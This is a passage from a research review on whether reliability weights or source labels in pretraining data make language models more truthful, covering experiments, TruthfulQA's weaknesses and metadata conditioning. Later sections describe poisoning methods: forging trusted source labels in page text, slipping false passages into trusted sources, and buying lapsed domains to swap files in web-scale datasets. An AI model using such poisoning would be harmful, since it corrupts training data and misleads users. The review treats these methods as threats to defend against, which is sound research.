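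Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally common. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one condition the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

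Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch, four times each, and measured how much probability they gave the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

The sum covers every error the program could have made on that problem, so a model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. The table also shows how often the correct solution beats one particular error, which is a more common test.

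| Parameters | Random errors: correct share | Random errors: correct solution wins | Consistent errors: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

(The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.)

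The head-to-head test greatly exaggerates the model's preference for truth. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten errors. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as each error, even though the model is equally likely to give a correct or an incorrect solution.

The small models in the top rows assign some probability to errors that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't show that they favour errors. On a similar corpus with no errors, the smallest model still assigned only 64% of its probability to the correct solution, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

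The largest model favored correct solutions over random errors by about nine points, but had no such preference when the errors followed a rule. A second corpus, from a different generator, gave almost the same results at that size, 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with rule-based ones. Krestnikov then trained models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. The correct share was 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with rule-based ones, so the extra size didn't help.

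### Why a consistent falsehood is harder to reject

A model can't predict a random error from the problem, so it has to memorize each one, which doesn't help it with the next problem. A consistent false rule predicts the text as well as the true rule does, so training doesn't push the model to drop it.

Krestnikov first explained the results by compression, the idea that models favor whichever set of answers takes less information to describe, but later withdrew that explanation. The main evidence for it was an experiment with several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's wins from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. It won more often only because the false solutions split the remaining probability between them.

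Predictability fits the results better. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts each false answer was off by. Models could learn that pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. Even so, in the model where Krestnikov measured it, the correct solution was nearly twice as probable as the specific error that the pattern produced. In one unexplained exception, the largest of the four original models gave the correct solution 55.6% when a rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct.

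Scattered errors are also less likely to mislead a model than one repeated error, even if the model has no bias towards true statements. Suppose 40% of the passages about a fact are correct and the other 60% contain twelve different errors, at 5% each. A model that reproduces these frequencies and gives its most probable answer will be right, but it will be wrong if the same 60% all repeat one myth. In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of the test problems after training with random errors, and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

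Krestnikov tested ordinary prose by replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs again showed no preference for the originals.

Source weights are therefore hardly needed to correct typing errors and careless dates, but they are more useful against myths and propaganda, because the people who spread these mostly repeat the same claim. Krestnikov's results also suggest that changing the proportions could have a large effect on such claims. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favored it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they favored it in 90%. If the effect is equally strong in the other direction, raising the truth's share from 40% to 63%, as in the earlier example, would make the model favor the truth.

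### Changing the ratio in a trained model

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the ratio of false to true text for models that already gave the right answers. They chose 52 facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest land animal, and paired each with a plausible false version, such as that the tiger is the fastest. They wrote both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, academic papers and social media, then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

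| False share of the new text | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

The abstract reports over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show this only near the top of that range. The largest model did worst, with about 64% false answers. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout, so the models mostly switched from the true version to the false one instead of becoming less certain.

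On these figures, a developer who cut the share of false text from 50% to 10% would eliminate about three-quarters of the false answers. This would take a weight ratio of nine to one if all the true text came from favoured sources and all the false text from others, and a higher ratio if the sources were mixed. The model also tended to keep the same answer for long periods and then switch suddenly, so a modest change in weights might have no effect on its answer about one fact but reverse its answer about another.

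The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the ratio, since the models were trained only on text about these facts. In a real corpus, a few false sentences would be scattered among billions of unrelated ones, and how often a fact appears is a less reliable predictor of whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, reports that models learned some facts that appeared fewer than about ten times in a stretch of training and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times.

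### From a learned fact to a true answer

A model that has learned the truth may still not use it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching copies on the true statements. After training on 1,000 statements per country, the misled models favoured the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests.

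Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play a guessing game. The model answered questions about whether a country's capital was among four given cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained copies. The falsehood therefore had less influence in the game than a direct question had suggested.

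Direct questions can also fail to reveal damage from false training. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training switched the model's pick from the true capital to the false one. Later training on true statements repaired the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

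The same paper includes a test with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. When a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text.

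The misleading wording produced these claims even when Tian and Rizoiu corrected the number in the posts to 24. This is a problem for reliability scores based on checking separate facts, because a model can still learn a false story from a source whose numbers are correct.

Models also confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees obviously true and obviously false claims, then judges surprising truths (such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year) and common misconceptions. Performance went up and down during pretraining instead of steadily improving. A model might therefore have read the right answer many times and still choose the one that sounds more plausible.

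### Errors that reliable text leaves in place

A model trained on a corpus with no false statements would still make mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will sometimes write errors. The paper shows that its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in an equal mixture of the two.

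Some facts follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, and for these the bound depends on how many facts appear only once:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once and has an answer other than "I don't know".
- m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.
- N is the number of training examples.
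- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from matching the frequencies in its training text.

With a billion examples, of which 20% appear once, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005 − δ, or about 19% for a well-calibrated model. It holds with at least 99% probability in the simplified setting.

The number of facts that appear only once in a sample indicates how many facts are missing from it. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of further questions will probably be about people whose birthdays the sample doesn't contain. Pretraining rewards a model for producing dates that look like the ones in its corpus, so it guesses. If it answered "I don't know" instead, its probabilities would no longer match the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't fix this because most benchmarks give no credit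 for that answer.

Source weighting can't supply facts that are missing from the corpus. Training on an obituary four times may help a model remember the person's birthday, but it teaches the model nothing about people who have no obituary in the corpus. Dropping a source also removes any facts that appear only there.

Uneven coverage also causes errors. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, give the example of a corpus that mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones. A model trained on it may learn to answer "red" for any shoes, although every sentence in the corpus is true. They find the wrong answers to which a model assigns high probability, then train it to lower that probability while also training it on the right answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 8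 billion parameters from 16% to 49%, while ordinary training on the facts raised it to 39%. The method needs a list of correct facts. Raising the weight of a whole source would leave the imbalance within it unchanged.

Source weighting could still reduce the errors that Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out", where a model repeats falsehoods from its corpus. They note that post-training already reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A weighting scheme could therefore noticeably improve a newly pretrained model but make much less difference to the chatbot built from it.

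Training on truer text doesn't automatically make a model more accurate, either. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning on Wikipedia-based text with fine-tuning on a model's own writing, after removing claims that the model's internal activity suggested were false. When Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, wrote biographies, 55% of its claims were correct after training on the Wikipedia text and 77% after training on its own filtered writing. For plot summaries, training on the Wikipedia text lowered the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 47% to 26%. One explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make statements it has no basis for. Because a model acquires its facts during pretraining, these results are a reason for caution about favouring reliable sources at that stage, but they don't show that doing so fails.

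### TruthfulQA and its weaknesses

*TruthfulQA* is the usual test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models did worst, perhaps because they were better at imitating what people write. All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, and recent models come close to the human score on a newer version of the test.

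The test suits source weighting because it targets consistent falsehoods, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more truths. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) summarizes problems with the multiple-choice versions. Turner and Kurzeja found that a small classifier could nearly match the best scores without seeing the questions, partly by picking the odd one out among the answers. The test's creators responded in 2025 with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Chandak and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 83% on the new version, again without seeing the questions.

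Namjoo and colleagues picked the correct answer from each pair 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using only six simple features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. Negative words helped most, because the correct reply to a question about a myth often denies something. The team removed the pairs in which the features revealed the correct answer most clearly and published the remaining 476, on which the six features did only slightly better than guessing.

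TruthfulQA scores could easily mislead someone testing source weights. Encyclopedias and fact-checkers may deny and qualify more often than other sites. A model trained on them four times might come to favor answers in that style, and its TruthfulQA score would rise even if it had learned no new facts.

TruthfulQA can also miss real changes. Churina and colleagues made their models give false answers to many basic questions, yet the models' scores mostly stayed about the same. The test has only 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of more than three points, which could be larger than the effect of a modest change in weights.

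### Judging the model's output instead of its sources

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), at Meta's FAIR laboratory, tested truthfulness directly after changing how pretraining works, without scoring any sources. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, they use a finished model to supervise the training of a new one. Their method cuts training text into pieces of 128 tokens. For each piece, the new model writes its own continuations of the preceding text. The finished model judges these, and training makes the best one more likely and the worst less likely. The finished model can also rewrite the original text to give the new model a better example, but the team used rewriting only in its safety experiments.

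The factuality experiment started from a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. The new model wrote 16 continuations each time. The judge gave a continuation 1 point if it made no false claims, 0.5 if it possibly made some and 0 if it definitely did, and added a score for general quality.

| | Starting model | Ordinary further pretraining | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of factuality tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
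| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |

The average may overstate the method's benefit, because the model that judged the training also graded most of the tests. TruthfulQA doesn't have this problem, since that test was multiple choice. Scores on it were about six or seven points higher than with ordinary pretraining, which is more than chance would normally produce, though the answer-style problem applies to them too.

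The judge can criticize individual claims, so this method doesn't depend on everything on a site being equally accurate. Source reliability still matters, because the judge is instructed to treat the original text as accurate and use it as the main reference. If that text repeats a myth, a continuation that contradicts the myth could lose points. The judge may also have learned the same myth from its own training corpus. Running a 120-billion-parameter judge on 16 attempts at every passage takes far more compute than looking up a site's weight, so a developer might use source weights for the whole corpus and a judge for a small part of it.

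### What discarding weak sources would cost

Tan and colleagues oppose simply deleting inaccurate text. A model trained only on good text gets no practice at responding well to bad text, which users will often supply.

Ravfogel and colleagues show how such practice could help a model recognize falsehood. They trained very small models on examples containing two facts. With probability ρ both facts were true, and otherwise both had random answers. A model that can tell from the first fact that it is reading false text knows to be less confident about the second. In the simplest case, this saves it

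H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of loss. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are false, 0.72 when a fifth are, and 0.08 when one in a hundred is. With no false examples there is nothing to gain. One model that trained only on true examples learned to ignore the first fact completely and couldn't cope with false text. A simpler model learned to separate true from false anyway, so the danger isn't certain. Models also learned the distinction when only 1% of the examples were false, which suggests that a low weight for unreliable sources may be safer than zero.

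Strict selection also loses knowledge. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate documents by how many facts and how much trivia they contained, but not by their accuracy. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 260 billion. The model trained on only the top-rated documents averaged 41.3 on ten tasks, compared with 45.0 for one trained on a random selection. It also answered only 1.5% of a set of real search questions correctly, compared with 4.1% for the random selection.

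Wettig and colleagues got better results with a softer rule, which gave each document a chance of selection proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its rating and τ controls how strict the selection is. With τ at 2, a document rated two points higher was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and the average rose to 46.2. *Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, which describes 28 models trained on different selections, likewise reports that a wide mixture of sources generally helped and that no single filter suited every purpose.

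Rare knowledge is often on sites that no one has rated. Badoni and colleagues, for example, got better results on knowledge tasks from poorly connected hosts than from central ones. An amateur historian's site may have the only account of a village railway, along with false claims about the pyramids. A model could also lose the ability to understand dialects because of a score meant to measure factual accuracy, since people who rarely see their dialect in newspapers or encyclopedias may write it mostly in forums and comments. None of these experiments measured that loss.

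### The trial that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train models from scratch on the same collection of rated sources and change only the weights. It would need at least four versions:

- All sources have equal weight.
- Reliable sources have more weight.
- The same set of weights is assigned to sources at random.
- Unreliable sources are left out, and the others have equal weight.

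Random weights are a necessary control because weighting changes how much text the model sees more than once in training. If they improved truthfulness as much as the reliability weights did, reliability wouldn't be the cause. The experimenters would also need to balance topic, language and text quality between reliable and unreliable sources, or they might only find that well-written pages make better training text.

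Before training, researchers should count how often the true and false versions of each test claim appear under each set of weights. If the models then failed to improve, researchers could use the counts to tell whether the weights had failed to make the true versions more common or the models had failed to learn them. They should test the models both before and after chatbot training, and include open questions, decisions that depend on the facts, obscure knowledge and dialects. Reliably detecting a difference of two percentage points between two models that score near 50% would take about 10,000 questions if each model answered a separate set, and probably fewer if they answered the same ones. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can give different scores.

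Nobody appears to have published such a trial, or even a simple comparison of truthfulness under reliability weights and equal weights. Krestnikov and Churina's team set the ratio of true to false text directly, so they did not test whether source scores can change it.

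## Labelling documents with their source instead of reweighting them

Dropping unreliable sources loses rare knowledge, and giving them a low weight makes the model learn less of everything in them, true or false. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and put a source label before each document. The model can then learn that one site's dates are usually right and that another site mostly publishes rumors, while still training on both.

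### How a label changes the prediction

Write c for the label and x_1, …, x_n for the tokens of the document. Training minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ_i log P_θ(x_i | c, x_1, …, x_{i−1})

The loss covers only the document's tokens, so the model uses the label to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) found in early tests that training on the label's tokens as well slightly lowered benchmark scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on documents that each began with a label giving their content type, language, domain and source. The loss included the label at first and left it out later, on the theory that the model had by then learned to use it.

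Without a label, the model has to guess the source from the text so far. *Steerable by Design* (2026) writes this as

P(x_i | x_<i) = Σ_f P(x_i | f, x_<i) · P(f | x_<i)

where x_<i is the text so far and f runs over the possible sources. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of an encyclopedia and a forum. After "The capital of Australia is", the encyclopedia continues with "Canberra" 98% of the time and the forum 60%. If nothing in the text hints at the source, an unlabeled model gives "Canberra" a probability of 79%. A labeled model gives 98% after the encyclopedia's label and 60% after the forum's. The forum's mistakes no longer affect answers under the encyclopedia's label, and the developer hasn't had to delete the forum.

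This benefit depends on a label in the prompt. Users won't normally type one, although the developer's software could add it. Labels would be more useful if they also changed how much the model learned from each document, because the model might then give better answers even when the prompt has no label.

### Learning which tag to believe

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed that labels can have this effect. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model as follows.

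1. They made two tags, each a random string of six characters, so that neither meant anything to the model beforehand.
2. They wrote definitions consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz stands for Cleopatra.
3. In the first training stage, the model saw definitions and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so xyz's occupation would be "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. One might identify abc as Socrates when the answers said that abc had lived in the UK.
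4. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. All of them were correct. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable one, and some a tag that the model had never seen.
5. The team then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases defined with the reliable tag than about those defined with the unreliable one. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with different random tags. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model later learned, though no one had designed it to.

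When the team asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?", the gap was wider. However, the model did even better on definitions with the never-seen tag, and the team couldn't explain why. When they merged the two stages into one, it did better with the reliable tag. In the two-stage setup, the model may have mainly learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag. If pretraining works the same way, a new website might get as much trust as a well-established one.

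The effect may arise partly because training on a reliable definition changes the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on questions about it. Before the second stage, the team found that this similarity was greater for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It shrank as the batch size (the number of examples per update) increased, and almost disappeared when each batch contained nearly the whole dataset, though accuracy also fell in general. Pretraining uses very large batches, so the effect could be weaker there. The team tested only artificial data.

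### Labels that warn of falsehood

A model can learn less from an unreliable source and still absorb some of its false information. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with unreliable definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned something from the false definitions even though this made its training answers harder to predict.

Explicit warnings do not reliably stop models from believing false documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on false documents with clear signs that they were false, the signs weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, likewise found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe the claim. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs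 believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted even when the documents appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website. Models trained on such documents still predicted that the singer Ed Sheeran would beat a 12-second sprinter by a massive margin.

The tags may have worked better than these warnings because the model had seen about 1,000 people's definitions with each tag, along with answers that confirmed or contradicted them. But a developer who keeps a conspiracy site in the corpus can't assume labelling it will make its claims harmless.

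### Junk text and storage capacity

Labels can also help a model store more useful facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of information about these people a model had stored. When the corpus contained only these biographies and each fact appeared 100 times, models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

They then filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the useful information that models stored fell by a factor of up to 20. A model with 100 million parameters would drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. Putting the same special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, leaving about 50 million bits. With 300 exposures instead of 100,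 labeled models stored as much as they had without junk, while unlabeled ones still stored only a third as much.

The models could learn without explicit instruction that the token marked useful text, because the facts after it recurred, whereas most people in the junk text appeared only once.

For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about reliability. The junk was too rare to learn, but it wasn't false. When Allen-Zhu and Li drew the junk from just 1,000 people, whose biographies were repeated many times, it did no harm even without labels. A propaganda site that makes the same claim on thousands of pages resembles the useful biographies more than the rare junk, so a model might learn to prioritize that site's label too.

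### Web addresses as labels

Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web text with a method they call MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The unlabeled phase was necessary because a model trained only on labeled text averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when the prompts had no labels, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. With the unlabeled phase, the average was 56.7, the same as for ordinary training on 240 billion tokens.

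The score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5. But ordinary training on 240 billion tokens and selecting text with a quality classifier each raised it to 37.8, so most of the gain wasn't specific to labels. The team ran each experiment only once.

The labels worked just as well when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a meaningless code. Labels describing each page's topic gave almost the same average, 56.6. The model therefore benefited from labels that grouped related documents, even when they didn't identify a group as coming from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may organize what it learns better without judging quality.

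Labels in the prompt could also steer the finished model. Its score on a set of everyday multiple-choice questions was 54.7 without a label, 60.9 with the web address of a trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of the forum 4chan. Across all ten benchmarks, labels chosen to suit each test, some of them made-up addresses, raised the average by only 0.5 points.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) got more mixed results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages and, for one model, put the full URL before 90% of the documents. After 60 billion tokens, that model matched one trained without URLs on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Without examples, the two models' final scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The team also tried MeCo and found no gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

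A follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more detailed labels.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score with 3 levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score with about 25 levels | 47.3 |
| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | 46.7 |
| Free description of topic and format | 47.3 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |

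Training with fine-grained quality scores also matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training using only 60 billion, but three-level scores gave no benefit. If trust scores behave like quality scores, labelling documents only as "reliable", "mixed" or "unreliable" may be too coarse to help. Combining the fine-grained scores with URLs didn't improve on URLs alone. The domain name accounted for about half of the URL's benefit. The rest of the URL often summarizes the page, so it describes the subject more than the source.

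Keeping the address may be especially useful for news, because the right answer to a question can depend on the country. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that pretraining on news with such labels gives a modest but consistent gain beyond the gain from adding them to prompts.

Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars, with labels that revealed which rules had produced each string. Half of the training strings had no label. The models then had to complete new strings, also without labels. With only the first five symbols, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings grammatically, while one trained with full labels completed none. With 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 83%. The labeled model was worse at working out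 the rules from a short sample. A brief question from a user also gives little context, although ordinary words reveal more than these symbols do.

### A closer look at KoCo

*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a label can make a model more truthful. The team trained the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens with three-part labels. A small language model used each page's text and URL to label its source type, content type and stability, meaning how long the information was likely to stay valid. A label might read "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". The team then put different labels before the TruthfulQA questions.

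| TruthfulQA score | Source named in the label | Content and stability named in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 40.39 | An official FAQ | Instructional, lasting |
| 37.89 | Official documents | Instructional, lasting |
| 36.61 | No label | No label |
| 35.35 | Reddit | Discussion, short-lived |
| 35.07 | 4chan | Opinion, short-lived |
| 34.75 | A personal account on x.com | Opinion, short-lived |

Li, Cai and Shen conclude that the model had learned which kinds of source are reliable. But the low-scoring labels also described the content as short-lived opinion or discussion, while the high-scoring labels described it as lasting and instructional. The team didn't report scores for instructional text from x.com or opinion from an official source, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the source and how much from the content's type and lifespan.

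The top two labels have the same content type and stability, but their scores differ by 2.5 points, nearly twice the gap between official documents and no label. Official documents aren't obviously less reliable than an official FAQ, but an FAQ looks much more like TruthfulQA, which consists of short questions and answers. The label may have helped mainly by signalling the question-and-answer format.

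The source part of the label made little difference when prompts had no label. Training without it gave a score of 36.32 instead of 36.61, a difference of about two of the 817 questions. Leaving out stability raised the score to 37.87. The team didn't report results for these models with a label in the prompt, so the source part could still matter there. Adding a plain web address chosen for the test to the original MeCo model's prompts didn't help, and its score went from 36.33 to 36.09.

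Filtering by text quality also did little. Further training on unfiltered text gave a score of 35.24, compared with 35.53 for training on the half that a quality classifier rated higher. But this training added only 8 billion tokens to an already trained model, which may have been too few for a larger effect to appear.

The TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret. An ordinary model with 0.3 billion parameters scored 50.73 after training on only 0.8 billion tokens, ten points more than the best result in the table. It had learned almost nothing by then and was barely better than guessing, with 52.1% correct on a test with two possible answers and 20.2% on one with five. A model that hasn't learned the popular myths has no tendency to choose them. After 8 billion tokens, this model's score had dropped to 43.42.

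The team also trained models from scratch with and without the three-part labels, then tested them without labels.

| Parameters and training tokens | Ordinary training | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion, 8 billion tokens | 43.42 | 48.28 |
| 0.6 billion, 8 billion tokens | 49.57 | 43.54 |
| 0.3 billion, 24 billion tokens | 41.63 | 39.52 |

The labels raised the TruthfulQA score in one run and lowered it in the other two, including the longest. In all three runs, the labeled model's average over ten benchmarks was 0.4 to 2.7 points higher. Labels may therefore help a model learn more from the same text without making it more truthful.

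### When false text carries a trusted label

If a model learns to rely on a tag, false text with that tag influences it more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw this when they made their tags 95% accurate instead of perfect. Definitions that had the reliable tag but contradicted the training answers influenced the model more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag did.

Jia and Wu (*Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, 2026) found a stronger version of this problem. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the correct answer. When they moved the mark to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 97% to 100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word had the same effect. Two of the models were told to ignore the mark but still followed it on 97% and 100% of the questions.

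Without any marks, the models got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The models relied on a mark more if it had been right more often in training. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misleading mark 5.3% of the time if the mark had been right in half of the training examples, and 94.6% of the time if it had always been right. These marks identified an answer, not a source, and fine-tuning rewarded the models far more directly for following them than pretraining would for trusting a website. The percentages therefore don't predict how strongly a model would follow a source label.

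The effect can extend to facts the model has never encountered. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about many false facts. Each document had its fact in a tag at the top, and the aim was for the models to accept any new false fact placed in the tag. On some tests, this worked almost as well as training a model on documents about the new fact itself, and the models believed more of the new facts as the number of training facts grew.

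A label can also give planted text a larger share of the relevant evidence than a weight would. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 correct passages about a fact, 20 of them from sources with a trusted label, and someone gets 10 false passages into those sources. The false passages are then a third of the trusted passages about the fact, but only about 1% of all the passages about it.

| How the developer uses the sources | False share of the evidence |
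|---|---|
| Equal weights, no labels | 1.0% |
| Trusted sources have a weight of 4 | 3.6% |
| Trusted label in the prompt | 33% |

With the trusted label in the prompt, the 980 correct passages from other sources no longer count, so the 10 false ones are weighed against only 20 correct ones. This assumes that the model keeps the evidence from each group of sources completely separate. Real models do so only partly, so the true figure would probably be lower.

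A label made of ordinary text is also easy to forge. Someone could write "URL: en.wikipedia.org" in the middle of a web page, and a model with that page in its prompt might treat the next paragraph as Wikipedia's. Writing style can also mislead the model about the source. *Steerable by Design* warns that a few sentences in the style of Reddit could put a model into a "Reddit mode", and proposes sending the source information through a separate channel that the model can read but the text can't change. This would stop someone from forging a label in a prompt, but it wouldn't help if a trusted host had published the false text, because the developer's software would then attach the genuine label.

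## How text gains weight it has not earned

A developer's software gives a source's label and weight to everything the source publishes. People who want their text to count for more can try to place it on a site that already has a good score. They can also improve the score of a site they own, or write text that a quality classifier will rate highly.

| What they do | What they exploit |
|---|---|
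| Raise their own source's score | The evidence behind the score, such as links or editorial policies |
| Take over a source that has a good score | The delay before the score reflects the new owner |
| Add text to a trusted source that accepts contributions | A single score for everything on the site |
| Suit the text to a quality classifier | The classifier's reliance on style |

Raising a source's own score usually takes the most work, because the other approaches either use a reputation that someone else has earned or don't need one. The method depends on how the score is calculated. Link farms inflate scores based on links, while a site that prints falsehoods could still earn points from NewsGuard by naming its editors and labeling its advertising.

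### Lapsed domains

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, often of images with captions. Users have to download the files themselves, perhaps years after the list was published. If a domain on the list has lapsed by then, somebody else can buy it and serve different files from the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten datasets with this weakness. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images.

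Older datasets contain more expired domains. About 6.5% of the images in a dataset from 2010 were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% for one from 2022. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a file. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already tried this. In a dataset for which they had the original images, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements.

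Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download program can check these hashes, but three large datasets released after the first version of the paper lack them. Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the other online images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

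Text corpora are less exposed to this attack because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so everyone who downloads the same crawl gets the same text. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can still affect the next crawl, especially if the developer's trust scores date from before the sale.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

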